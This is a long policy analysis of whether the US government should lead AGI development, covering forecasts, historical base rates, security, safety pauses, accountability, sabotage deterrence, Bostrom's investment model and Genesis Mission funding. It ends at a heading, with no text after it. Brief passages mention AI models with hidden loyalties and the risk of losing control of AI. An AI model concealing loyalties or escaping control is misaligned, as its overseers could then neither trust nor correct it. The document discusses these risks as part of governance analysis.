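| Form | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | Rivals may work badly together |
| Single contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build the system | Congress may be slow to provide money |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | These laboratories are far behind |
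| Nationalisation | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand fast action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A foreign rival might make a military breakthrough | Companies don't need forcing |

The forms that rely most on the companies' cooperation make up 23 of the 34 points. The low figure for nationalisation covers only a takeover in the middle of the project.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a successful state-led project. Four of them reasoned that national security would be the main motive for such a project. Others pointed out that the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and that a military project might have to exclude the many foreign researchers at leading laboratories.

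Three people thought national security might push the government to act, especially if China seemed close to catching up. Four expected officials to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government was ready. That last argument has become stronger since 2025. If AIR-10 arrives by the end of 2028, it is already almost too late to start a state laboratory that needs two years to get going. The government would have to work through existing companies by forming a consortium, contracting with them or taking them over.

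Participants' answers changed little after the discussion. Their first answers closely predicted their final ones (an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match), and their intervals stayed about as wide. The organisers tried three other ways of combining the answers, and none made a dramatic difference. But no statistical method can make up for having only eleven participants, some of whom the organisers found through their own networks. For comparison, the organisers cite the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time gave a probability of only 13% on a slightly different question, whether a "government project" would develop transformative AI.

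### How past inventions give answers from 23% to 78%

The organisers also showed participants 35 past American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb, and worked out which had come from state-led projects. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases, and then adjust for what is different this time. Deciding which cases are similar is difficult, and AGI fits into at least five groups.

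| Type of innovation | Why AGI might belong | Share that was state-led |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI systems | It would grow out of them | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | It would affect most industries | 40% |
| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | It could cure diseases or make weapons | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | It is hard to build and may not work | 63% |
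| Megaprojects | It costs a great deal | 78% |

Someone who thinks of AGI as the next AI model therefore starts at 23%, while someone who thinks of it as the next Apollo programme starts at 78%, even if they agree on every historical fact. When Gibbons objects to nuclear analogies, he is partly objecting to starting at the top of this table.

The organisers built a tool that let participants choose how much weight to give each group. Equal weights give 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the historical data, but their average stayed well below 59%. It was close to the 34% that would result from giving earlier AI four-fifths of the weight and megaprojects one-fifth (0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 78%).

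Private spending has weakened the argument for a state-led AGI programme based on past megaprojects, defined here as projects that cost more than 0.1% of GDP. One suggested reason that governments lead such projects is that they have more money than any single company. Today 0.1% of US GDP is about $30 billion. Amazon expects to spend seven times that in 2026, and Meta expects to spend more than four times as much. The federal government still has far more money than Amazon, but companies can now fund projects of this size without it.

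In a separate count of important innovations from 1886 to 2023, the American government controlled 7.7 out of 27.5 cases, a base rate of 28%. The decimals come from innovations that several organisations developed together. Control here means making at least half of the important decisions about development and use, which is a looser test than the workshop's.

The count draws on three of the groups in the table (general-purpose technologies, ambitious projects and technologies with both helpful and harmful uses), yet it comes out lower than all three. This is probably because it includes inventions from other countries, which the workshop's data left out and which the American government had little chance of controlling. The 28% is therefore an estimate of the chance that Washington will control the first AGI wherever it is built, while the workshop assumed the system would be American. The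 two numbers are not independent support for a figure of around 30%.

The 28% also depends on debatable labels. The count classes the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers worked without the government, although the armed forces later paid for much of its development. Decoding the human genome counts as zero for the government, although the government largely funded it. If each counted as one full government-controlled case, the base rate would rise to 35%. The label for AI is also debatable, because it could depend on whether the decisive step turns out to be a scientific idea, a huge training run or some later use of the model.

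A serious conflict with China would be a better reason to expect a state-led programme than another rise in the price of chips. In the historical cases, the government controlled 35% of innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War, but 19% of those made in peacetime. It controlled 38% of expensive innovations (those that would cost over a billion dollars at today's scale) and 24% of cheaper ones. The expensive group has only eight cases, so relabelling one would move its rate by more than 12 points. The wartime difference is based on a few more cases and has a clearer cause, since several of those projects existed only because of a war.

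## What would be gained and lost if the state led?

A war or a crisis could make a state-led programme more likely without making it a good idea. Supporters expect such a programme to protect AI models from theft, let developers slow down when a model looks dangerous, make the people in charge answer to the public, and bring a military advantage. Opponents mostly want the same things, but they think the government could get them without running the programme, or that trying to get them would provoke China.

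Supporters disagree about what to build. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. It argues that the government could afford more than one attempt because AGI, unlike the space race, isn't purely a matter of hardware. That is hard to reconcile with the budgets above, the smallest of which was $27 billion a year. The memo's most concrete proposal is a large AI cluster on a military base in the Washington area, where permits would come quickly and military engineers could help build it. A general would lead the project under the president's AI adviser, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine programme.

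Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, propose a more permanent arrangement in which the government would own and run cloud computing, data and models. It would also regulate private AI companies much as it regulates public utilities, and those companies would keep building their own models.

### Would the models be harder to steal?

Others share the fear of Chinese spies that Aschenbrenner expresses in *Situational Awareness*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, with weak points including the chip supply chain, staff and the signals that equipment gives off. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights.

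But a government can help AI companies without leading them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists ways the United States already guards secrets at private defence companies. It vets their staff, limits what they may share with foreigners, places its own employees in their plants and blocks unwelcome investors. It could do all of this at an AI company and still let the company decide when to train its models.

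Merging the companies might improve security further. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But thieves can also get in through people and buildings, and a big enough project could have more of both than the separate companies had. China would also try harder to break in, perhaps before the defences were ready. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal but more tempting, and doesn't know which effect would be larger. The gain is clearer against weaker thieves, who would face the same defences without China's resources.

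Staffing would also be difficult. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American project would have to be Chinese nationals. Excluding them would lose people the project needed. Katzke and Futerman add in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that extreme security could put off talented researchers of any nationality, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

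Chessen and Martell object that AI knowledge has spread around the world since 2017 and that trying to restrict it would mostly hold back the United States. This argument is stronger against secret research than against guarding model weights, because a programme could publish many of its methods and still keep the finished model on very few computers.

### Would developers have more room to slow down?

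A private developer that pauses for safety may lose its lead to a competitor. If the government merged the leading companies into one project, that worry would largely go away inside the United States. Pooling their chips should also extend the American lead over China, and the project could use part of that lead to pause. By the estimate above, pooling is equivalent to about 11 months of growth in compute, so it might allow a pause of about that length if China did nothing in response.

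Forethought expects China to respond, perhaps by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan to cut off American chips. The American project might lose time to bureaucracy, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it embarrassing to stop. Competition can also improve safety, because rival companies examine one another's models and want to look responsible. The parallel programmes in the Special Competitive Studies Project memo, with their "ambitious timelines", would bring back some of the racing that a merger is supposed to remove.

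Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development and asks how to make such a project safer if it happens. The paper lists three priorities, although its abstract mentions four. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for the world after AGI. It should also have seven safety features:

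| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after set increases in compute and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pauses | Engineers or leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage needs evidence that it is safe |
| Board | Technical experts with legal powers from Congress approve or block new models |
| Audit | Internal auditors check how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
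| Geopolitics division | Specialists follow rivals' progress and plan for attacks, theft and attempted power grabs |
| Verification | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research |

Under the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse reviews, OpenAI tests its models at every doubling of "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic tests at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over the 500-fold increase in Berg and Ho's national project, those rules would trigger eight, four and three reports respectively, before counting any gain from better methods. For emergencies, the paper's model is CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC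 cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Most of these features would also work at private companies if Congress required them, and the draft SAFE AI Act already contains something like the power to pause. A state-led programme could go further by removing the domestic competitors who make it hard to pause. But officials would still have to decide to pause, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders afraid of losing to a rival would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of the AI. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable before the first atomic test.

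### Who would be accountable?

A few executives currently decide whether to release the most powerful models. Gibbons compares them with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, to show how dangerous it is to give one person so much responsibility. Aschenbrenner makes the same point more bluntly, objecting to "random CEOs" having the nuclear button.

The nuclear comparison is less helpful as an argument for state leadership. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, according to polling that Gibbons cites, and handing AI to the White House could recreate that arrangement. Harm from AI also comes largely from people misusing models after release, whereas nuclear weapons are never released to the public. A government worried about misuse therefore needs power over releases, which it can have without building AI itself. Tooze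 (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more generally that people turn to history when they are uncertain and tend to find a reassuring story. The nuclear arms race is a reassuring precedent partly because we know the world survived it.

Sitaraman and Pascal are more concerned about dependence on contractors. They point to Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine and warn that a company could withhold a vital service because its leaders disagree with government policy. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the United States makes its own ships and weapons and should treat AI the same way. But private companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman develop and produce most advanced American weapons, as Bostrom notes. The government controls them through contracts and regulation, and as their main customer. It has less control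 over an AI company that earns most of its money from other customers.

A government programme might not be very accountable either. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after President Roosevelt died. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret, military AGI project would destroy public trust in AI, citing nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but its association with weapons helped to turn the public against it. The cost of building reactors also contributed. They prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, with money for education, energy, shared data and safety research. Little of that would require the government to train a frontier model, so much of their programme could go ahead without state leadership.

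The most serious objection is that a successful project could be too powerful for anyone to hold to account. Katzke and Futerman reason that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier. Forethought argues that having only one project would increase this danger. Competing companies employ experts who could detect a model with hidden loyalties, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which gives many people access to powerful AI. A single project would remove both protections and tie the developer more closely to the government.

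Careful design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests limiting the project to initial training and safety testing, after which it would share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht wants security arrangements that divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders. Forethought still doubts that such rules would hold, since a project with enormous power could ignore them. This is the main reason its best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good.

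Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has a more immediate worry, which is free speech. Officials who control AI companies can press them to change what their models tell people. He cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The danger is greatest if the state takes over the models the public uses. A military laboratory working alongside private companies would have much less influence over what people read.

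### Could a government find the people and the ideas?

Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to attract "a more affordable mission-driven staff". These employees would build systems for public purposes and help agencies judge what contractors offer. Companies would have to charge less if they knew the government could do the work itself.

Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* calls the idea of affordable AI experts "patently absurd". Lockwood, who has worked on large government supercomputers and now works in AI infrastructure, argues that the government will keep losing staff to industry until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Pay may be the easiest of these to fix, since salaries are a small part of the budgets above, while Congress can't create a good workplace through legislation.

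Lockwood also accuses the paper of ignoring partnerships that already work. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the department's computers. The government gets its machines without designing chips or owning every layer of the technology. Lockwood asks for evidence that in-house work is faster than contracting. This is fair, because much of the case for public AI rests on bad experiences with defence contractors. But his own example has limits, since the Frontier supercomputer took four years and the department's planned AI machines are still small by the standards of the leading companies. He also says that he is not an expert in AI or policy. His criticism is strongest against a government laboratory that does everything itself, because a consortium or a single contractor would use the companies'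 own staff.

Thierer thinks a state programme would have a more basic problem than recruitment. Nobody knows in advance which methods and products will succeed, so companies try many and the market drops the failures. Officials would have to choose before that evidence existed, and companies would put their effort into pleasing them. Thierer's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) draws a similar contrast between Silicon Valley and Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled technology hub. South Korea's contest is a more recent warning, because its judges eliminated the team with the best benchmark score.

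How much this matters depends on what AGI still needs. The same Soviet system put the first satellite and the first man into space. Hayek, whom the IMF article cites, thought that planners could handle standardised operations but would struggle with technological uncertainty. A government could manage the construction if AGI mainly requires scaling up known methods, but if it requires a new idea, a single programme could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong one. Running several programmes would reduce that risk but cost several times as much.

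Markets also neglect some lines of research. Chessen and Martell complain that private investment is heavily concentrated on generative AI and one design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models. They want public money for alternatives, partly in case China finds a better one. The government can fund these alternatives without taking charge of the main effort.

### Would it bring a military advantage?

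The Special Competitive Studies Project memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI and criticises the lack of a US national programme with the same goal. It says a coordinated effort could secure American dominance for the next century. Chessen and Martell think it's a mistake to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon", because a country's strength will depend on how well it uses AI throughout its economy and armed forces. If they are right, reaching AGI a few months early is worth much less than the memo suggests.

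If they are wrong, there is another problem. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence could overpower all the others. Its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it from finishing. Spying on an American project would help China keep up, but China might attack if it couldn't spy. The project could avoid both outcomes only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the work had got, or thought it could win the race itself. In the last case the race would be close, leaving no time for safety.

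Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the sabotage might proceed. Spies would first identify targets. Insiders or hackers could then quietly interfere with a training run so that the model came out mediocre. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

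Moving the computers deep underground would offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. Even a very fast build of a large cluster normally takes 16 months, so an underground one would take four to nearly seven years. The total cost would be several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

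History partly supports these fears. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the malicious software that targeted Iran's nuclear programme, and recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Quiet sabotage therefore seems much more likely than a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo recommends preparing options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turn against the United States. Chinese officials could easily reason the same way.

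A private company close to superintelligence might face the same attacks, since its rivals would care more about what the model could do than about who had paid for it. A state-led programme would also have a declared national aim and perhaps a single huge site that satellites could watch. Today's frontier chips are spread over many data centres and also do commercial work, which makes both the target and the motive less obvious.

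*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in some circumstances but doubts that it could stop AI progress permanently. The paper warns that if the leading projects became very hard to hack, countries could threaten one another only with missiles.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement, and they model the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma". Each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the country that held back, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.) Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then scores 10*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

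That threshold is very low, and it depends on the made-up scores. If winning alone scored 8 instead of 2, and being left behind scored −10 instead of 0, a country would need to be 85% sure that its rival would not race before holding back itself. Supporters of a national programme generally fear being left behind more than anything else, so they can accept the model and still want to race.

Inspections could supply some of the missing trust. Katzke and Futerman think they would work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Today's companies, however, use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. A separate government site would be easier to inspect, so state leadership could make an agreement more practical if both countries wanted one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest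 could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

### Costs that private racing already imposes

A state-led programme should be compared with the race already happening. Private companies have models worth stealing, commercial reasons to hurry and unelected executives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Keeping the government out of the laboratories wouldn't remove that risk if American and Chinese companies kept racing with their governments' encouragement.

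If the state led, taxpayers would have to buy the chips that investors now pay for. The government would also be inspecting its own work, and officials who had promised the president a model by a certain date would find it hard to report that it was unsafe.

The size of these new losses depends on the form of the programme. If the state used a single contractor, the other companies could stay in business, and their experts could still notice when something was wrong. A consortium of all the leading companies would absorb most of those experts, even if it cost the Treasury very little.

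### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom proposes to leave AGI with one or more companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, including rivals such as China, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government would regulate the companies and could halt work on more advanced models until they met its safety standards. In return it would promise not to nationalise them or single them out for punitive taxes. This wouldn't be a state-led programme, because the government would have no automatic right to the model.

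The idea is to give powerful people a financial reason to leave the companies alone. Wealthy American shareholders would resist a government takeover, and a foreign government that expected to profit would have less reason to race or sabotage. Bostrom compares the model with three others. One is an American Manhattan Project, and another is an international laboratory like CERN, for which Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. The third is based on Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built a global satellite network and allocated votes largely by members' investment and use.

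| Bostrom's criteria | Open global investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Investors anywhere | US government | Member states jointly | Member states, largely by investment |
| Public money | Little or none | Massive | Massive | Large, and hard for some members to find |
| Legal basis | Existing company law | A new national body | A new international body | A new treaty organisation |
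| Appeal to today's AI companies | High | Lower | Lower | Lower, though they could win contracts |
| What other countries get | Shares in profits and votes | No guaranteed share | A role for members | Profits and votes, perhaps free of US tax |

Bostrom thinks a CERN for AGI would be especially hard to secure, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. But it might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other powers. None of the four models would prevent rival projects. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by building its own network, Intersputnik.

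Bostrom also argues that global investment would be fairer than American nationalisation. On a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything, he estimates the inequality of world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned only by Americans, in equal shares, would score 0.96, since Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the difference between them is small for such a rough estimate.

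Control could be more concentrated than profits. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each, while a special class that might go to the founders has 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares were in that class, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom describes the numbers as illustrative and would prefer to spread both votes and profits widely. He is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. If the government backed a single company and held back its competitors, many of Forethought's worries about concentrated power would apply again.

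The promise not to nationalise is the hardest part to believe. Bostrom suggests backing it with treaties, data centres abroad and even digital keys held by foreign governments. If enough of those governments stopped sending signals, the American data centres would shut down. Investors would most need that protection in a national emergency, when Washington would be least willing to let foreign governments switch off its most important computers.

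## What can public money do if private firms build the models?

Bostrom's plan would cost the Treasury little or nothing, but governments usually spend money on industries they consider vital. If companies build the models and the government still wants to spend on AI, it should fund work that the companies would not do. Economists use the term "additionality" for the extent to which public money produces something that private money would not have.

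Suppose a company plans to spend $300 million on a project and the government gives it $100 million. If the company still spends its own $300 million, the total rises to $400 million and the whole grant is additional. If it cuts its own spending to $250 million, only half of the grant is additional. If it cuts its own spending to $200 million, the total stays at $300 million and taxpayers have given $100 million to the shareholders. A grant can also raise total spending by more than its own size, for instance by paying for a risky first stage that persuades investors to fund the second.

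Nobody can observe what a company would have spent without a grant. Economists usually estimate it from similar companies that got no grant, which is difficult when there are only a few frontier developers and a national programme might fund them all.

A public grant of $1 billion for data centres would add only about 0.14% to the four biggest spenders' planned capital expenditure for 2026, even if it displaced no private spending. The same sum could make a large difference to work that companies neglect.

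### What a billion dollars would buy

| Use | Why firms underspend | What $1 billion might buy | How it could displace private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and safety research | Rivals can copy the results, and outsiders bear much of the harm from accidents | 1,000 researchers for a year | Public institutes hire away the companies' own researchers |
| Independent testing | A bad result can delay a product | 200 testers for five years | Taxpayers pay for audits that companies would have bought |
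| Academic computing | Universities can't outbid commercial customers | 36,000 H100-equivalents | Companies stop donating computing time |
| Power and permitting | Grid upgrades also help competitors | 0.9 gigawatts of gas plant | Companies stop building their own plants |
| Secure facilities | Theft harms the country as well as the company | Extra protection for 0.3 gigawatts | Companies spend less on their own guards |
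| Loans and guarantees | Lenders avoid very long or unfamiliar projects | $10 billion of lending, if a tenth of it is lost | Companies swap ordinary loans for cheaper public ones |
| Promised purchases | Some products have only one likely customer | $1 billion of products, paid for on delivery | Agencies promise to buy what companies would have made anyway |

These amounts use the prices in the budgets above, such as $1 million a year for each staff member and about $27,500 for each H100-equivalent, including its share of the building's cost. The security figure is the least reliable because it depends on the middle budget's guess about the cost of protection.

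There is a good case for spending public money on research, but the number of people who can do it limits what the money achieves. If a public institute hires a hundred safety researchers from Anthropic, it moves their research and perhaps makes it more open, but adds little. Training new researchers adds more, though it takes years. Funding alternatives to the transformer, as Chessen and Martell want to do, would probably add more than funding another project on today's designs, since companies already pay for plenty of those.

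The government might reasonably pay for testing to make auditors independent of developers, even if the number of tests stayed the same. Frontier developers are already required to hire outside auditors, so public money might replace their spending rather than add to it. But an auditor who relies on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient that a publicly paid auditor doesn't.

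Permitting is by far the cheapest thing for the government to fund, and companies can't legally buy permits themselves. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* describes a federal bargain in which data centres get faster permits and access to federal land, while the big technology companies pay for grid upgrades and dedicated power. Hiring more officials to process applications would fit that bargain, but building power plants for the companies would replace money they have already committed.

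In security, too, public money adds most when it pays for services a company can't provide for itself, such as vetting staff against intelligence files and warning about foreign spies. Companies have their own reasons to pay for ordinary security.

A promise to buy can get a company to develop something that only the government needs, such as a model for classified networks. It would have little effect on general-purpose models. A $1 billion order would be about 1.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, too little to change what the company builds next.

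### Computers for universities

Academics who study AI often can't afford to run experiments on large models. The main federal programme to help them is the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers and students computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run it as a pilot since January 2024, relying heavily on computers that other agencies lend and credits that companies donate. The federal task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

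If all of that money went on chips and buildings, it would buy about 95,000 H100-equivalents, around a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Universities couldn't compete at the frontier with so little computing power, but they could test open models that others had trained and study how they work. They would also depend less on computing credits donated by companies, which matters when a researcher's findings could embarrass the donor.

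There is no sign that Congress has provided anything close to $2.6 billion, and the resource's 2027 funding is unsettled because the NSF's is. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that senators, unlike the House, want a modest increase for the NSF. A stopgap measure keeps the government running until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

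### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the secretary of energy in charge of carrying it out. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Energy was an obvious choice because it has 17 national laboratories and, at the time, ran the world's three fastest supercomputers.

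Its main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify computers the mission could use, and 270 days (until late August 2026) to try to show the platform working on one of the challenges. The first list had 26 challenges, and FedScoop reports that it has since grown to 33.

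The order came with no money. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and the text makes one task after another "subject to available appropriations". The sums came later:

| Announced | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department projects, largely at national laboratories |
| March 2026 | $293 million | An Energy Department call for proposals |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies |
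| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Partners' computing credits, model access, expertise and some direct funding |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger Energy Department projects |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |

These rows probably overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. GovConWire also lists a $1 billion partnership with Japan, the mission's first foreign participant.

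News reports often combined the $5 billion with the 278 research projects that the Energy Department announced on the same day. Skinner (2026), for example, wrote that the awards would share up to $5 billion, an average of $18 million each. But according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the projects came from its own $293 million call for proposals, which works out to about $1 million each. That fits Lockwood's account of the call, under which smaller teams could get less than $1 million for six to nine months, just enough to show that an idea might work.

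Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection only started negotiations, and the department could still withdraw. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports more than 5,000 applications, so about one in 18 was selected. The number of applications might mean that scientists have many good AI projects that nobody else will fund, or that they were short of money and applied for whatever was available.

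### How much of the Genesis money is new?

Much of the public money comes from other research budgets. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that Kratsios told a House committee the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Lockwood points out that the first $320 million included $79 million for a scientific computing programme and $16 million for a fusion facility, and that some of this funding predates the mission. As he understands it, the $293 million came out of other offices' research budgets, and those offices then had to compete to win it back.

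According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), for example, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing. All of it would have been moved from the department's Office of Science. Total science spending would have risen by $116 million, so at most a tenth of the new office's budget was new money. Basic energy sciences would have lost 20% of their funding, and biological and environmental research 54%. A House spending bill included no money for the new office and a small increase for the Office of Science.

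Redirected money can still be additional in the sense used here, because no company was going to pay for an AI model of rare childhood cancers. But redirecting it takes funding from other research, some of which supplies data for AI systems. For example, the biology programme facing a 54% cut supports the Joint Genome Institute, which is reorganising its data so that AI systems can analyse them.

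The Defense Department's share looks more like growth, though the money may also have come from other projects. FedScoop reports that the department was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

The companies' $2.4 billion is private, but it isn't cash the mission can spend as it likes. Wilkinson reports $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) reports another $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, which leaves $400 million for the other six companies.

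A credit's list price can be much higher than its cost to the donor or its value to the user. Say a company donates $200 million of computing at list price, large customers normally get 30% off, and serving the researchers costs the company $80 million. The researchers could have bought the same computing for $140 million, and it is worth that to them only if they wanted that much. The company has spent $80 million and introduced thousands of scientists to its products. If its computers are full, however, the donation also costs it sales to other customers, which gives it a reason to serve researchers last. 凤凰网 notes that it is unclear how the companies will reserve capacity for researchers when computing is scarce and expensive.

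### Why Genesis is not a programme to build AGI

The Department of Energy's new projects are ambitious uses of AI, but none of them is an attempt to build AGI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project can cause confusion about this, and so can the department's vocabulary. In October it described the projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". They include a simulation of a fusion machine, a larger database of RNA structures and a tool for designing microchips that survive in space.

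The order defines the mission as an effort "to accelerate the application of AI" to scientific discovery. Its stated aim is to double America's research output. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists practical challenges: making the electricity grid more reliable, designing weapon components faster and detecting disease in veterans earlier. The order provides for training new models for particular scientific fields, but the mission relies on the companies that already make general-purpose models to supply those.

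Genesis probably adds the most to what companies would do anyway when it opens up data that only the government has. The Department of Veterans Affairs holds health records and genomes from the Million Veteran Program, and NASA has over 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft. A company couldn't collect this data itself, and it has little reason to clean and label it for everyone else.

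### SEMATECH, the chip consortium of 1987

Some supporters of a national effort want the government to do more for the AI industry itself. Their favourite precedent is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies and the government formed in 1987, after Japanese manufacturers had taken much of the market. A Pentagon advisory board had warned that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign chips.

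According to an essay in Hamiltonian Journal, SEMATECH's member companies paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the Defense Department paid the other half through DARPA, its advanced research agency. The companies set the research agenda, which focused on manufacturing. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so it never competed with its members. Independent auditors checked how it spent public money, and the secretary of defence had oversight. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after fiscal 1996. By then the government had contributed about $870 million and the members $863 million.

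American companies regained the lead in semiconductors in the early 1990s, and the essay attributes the recovery directly to SEMATECH. It also cites $34.7 billion in tax revenue, 40 times the federal contribution. But by then the United States had also negotiated a trade agreement with Japan, South Korean companies were taking memory-chip sales from the Japanese, and Intel was earning large profits from microprocessors. Crediting SEMATECH with all that revenue assumes that these other changes would not have been enough for the industry to recover without it.

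In the mid-1990s, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by around $300 million a year. They argued that this was consistent with members sharing results instead of each paying for the same experiments. That is a real benefit, but it weakens the case for a subsidy, because if the members were saving $300 million a year, they had good reason to pay the government's $100 million share themselves.

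After 1996 the consortium carried on without federal money. Supporters take this as proof that a public programme can end on time. It also suggests that by then the companies would have paid for most of what the subsidy bought. The government's money may have mattered more at the beginning, when fierce competitors had to be persuaded to work together.

### The proposal for a National AGI Consortium

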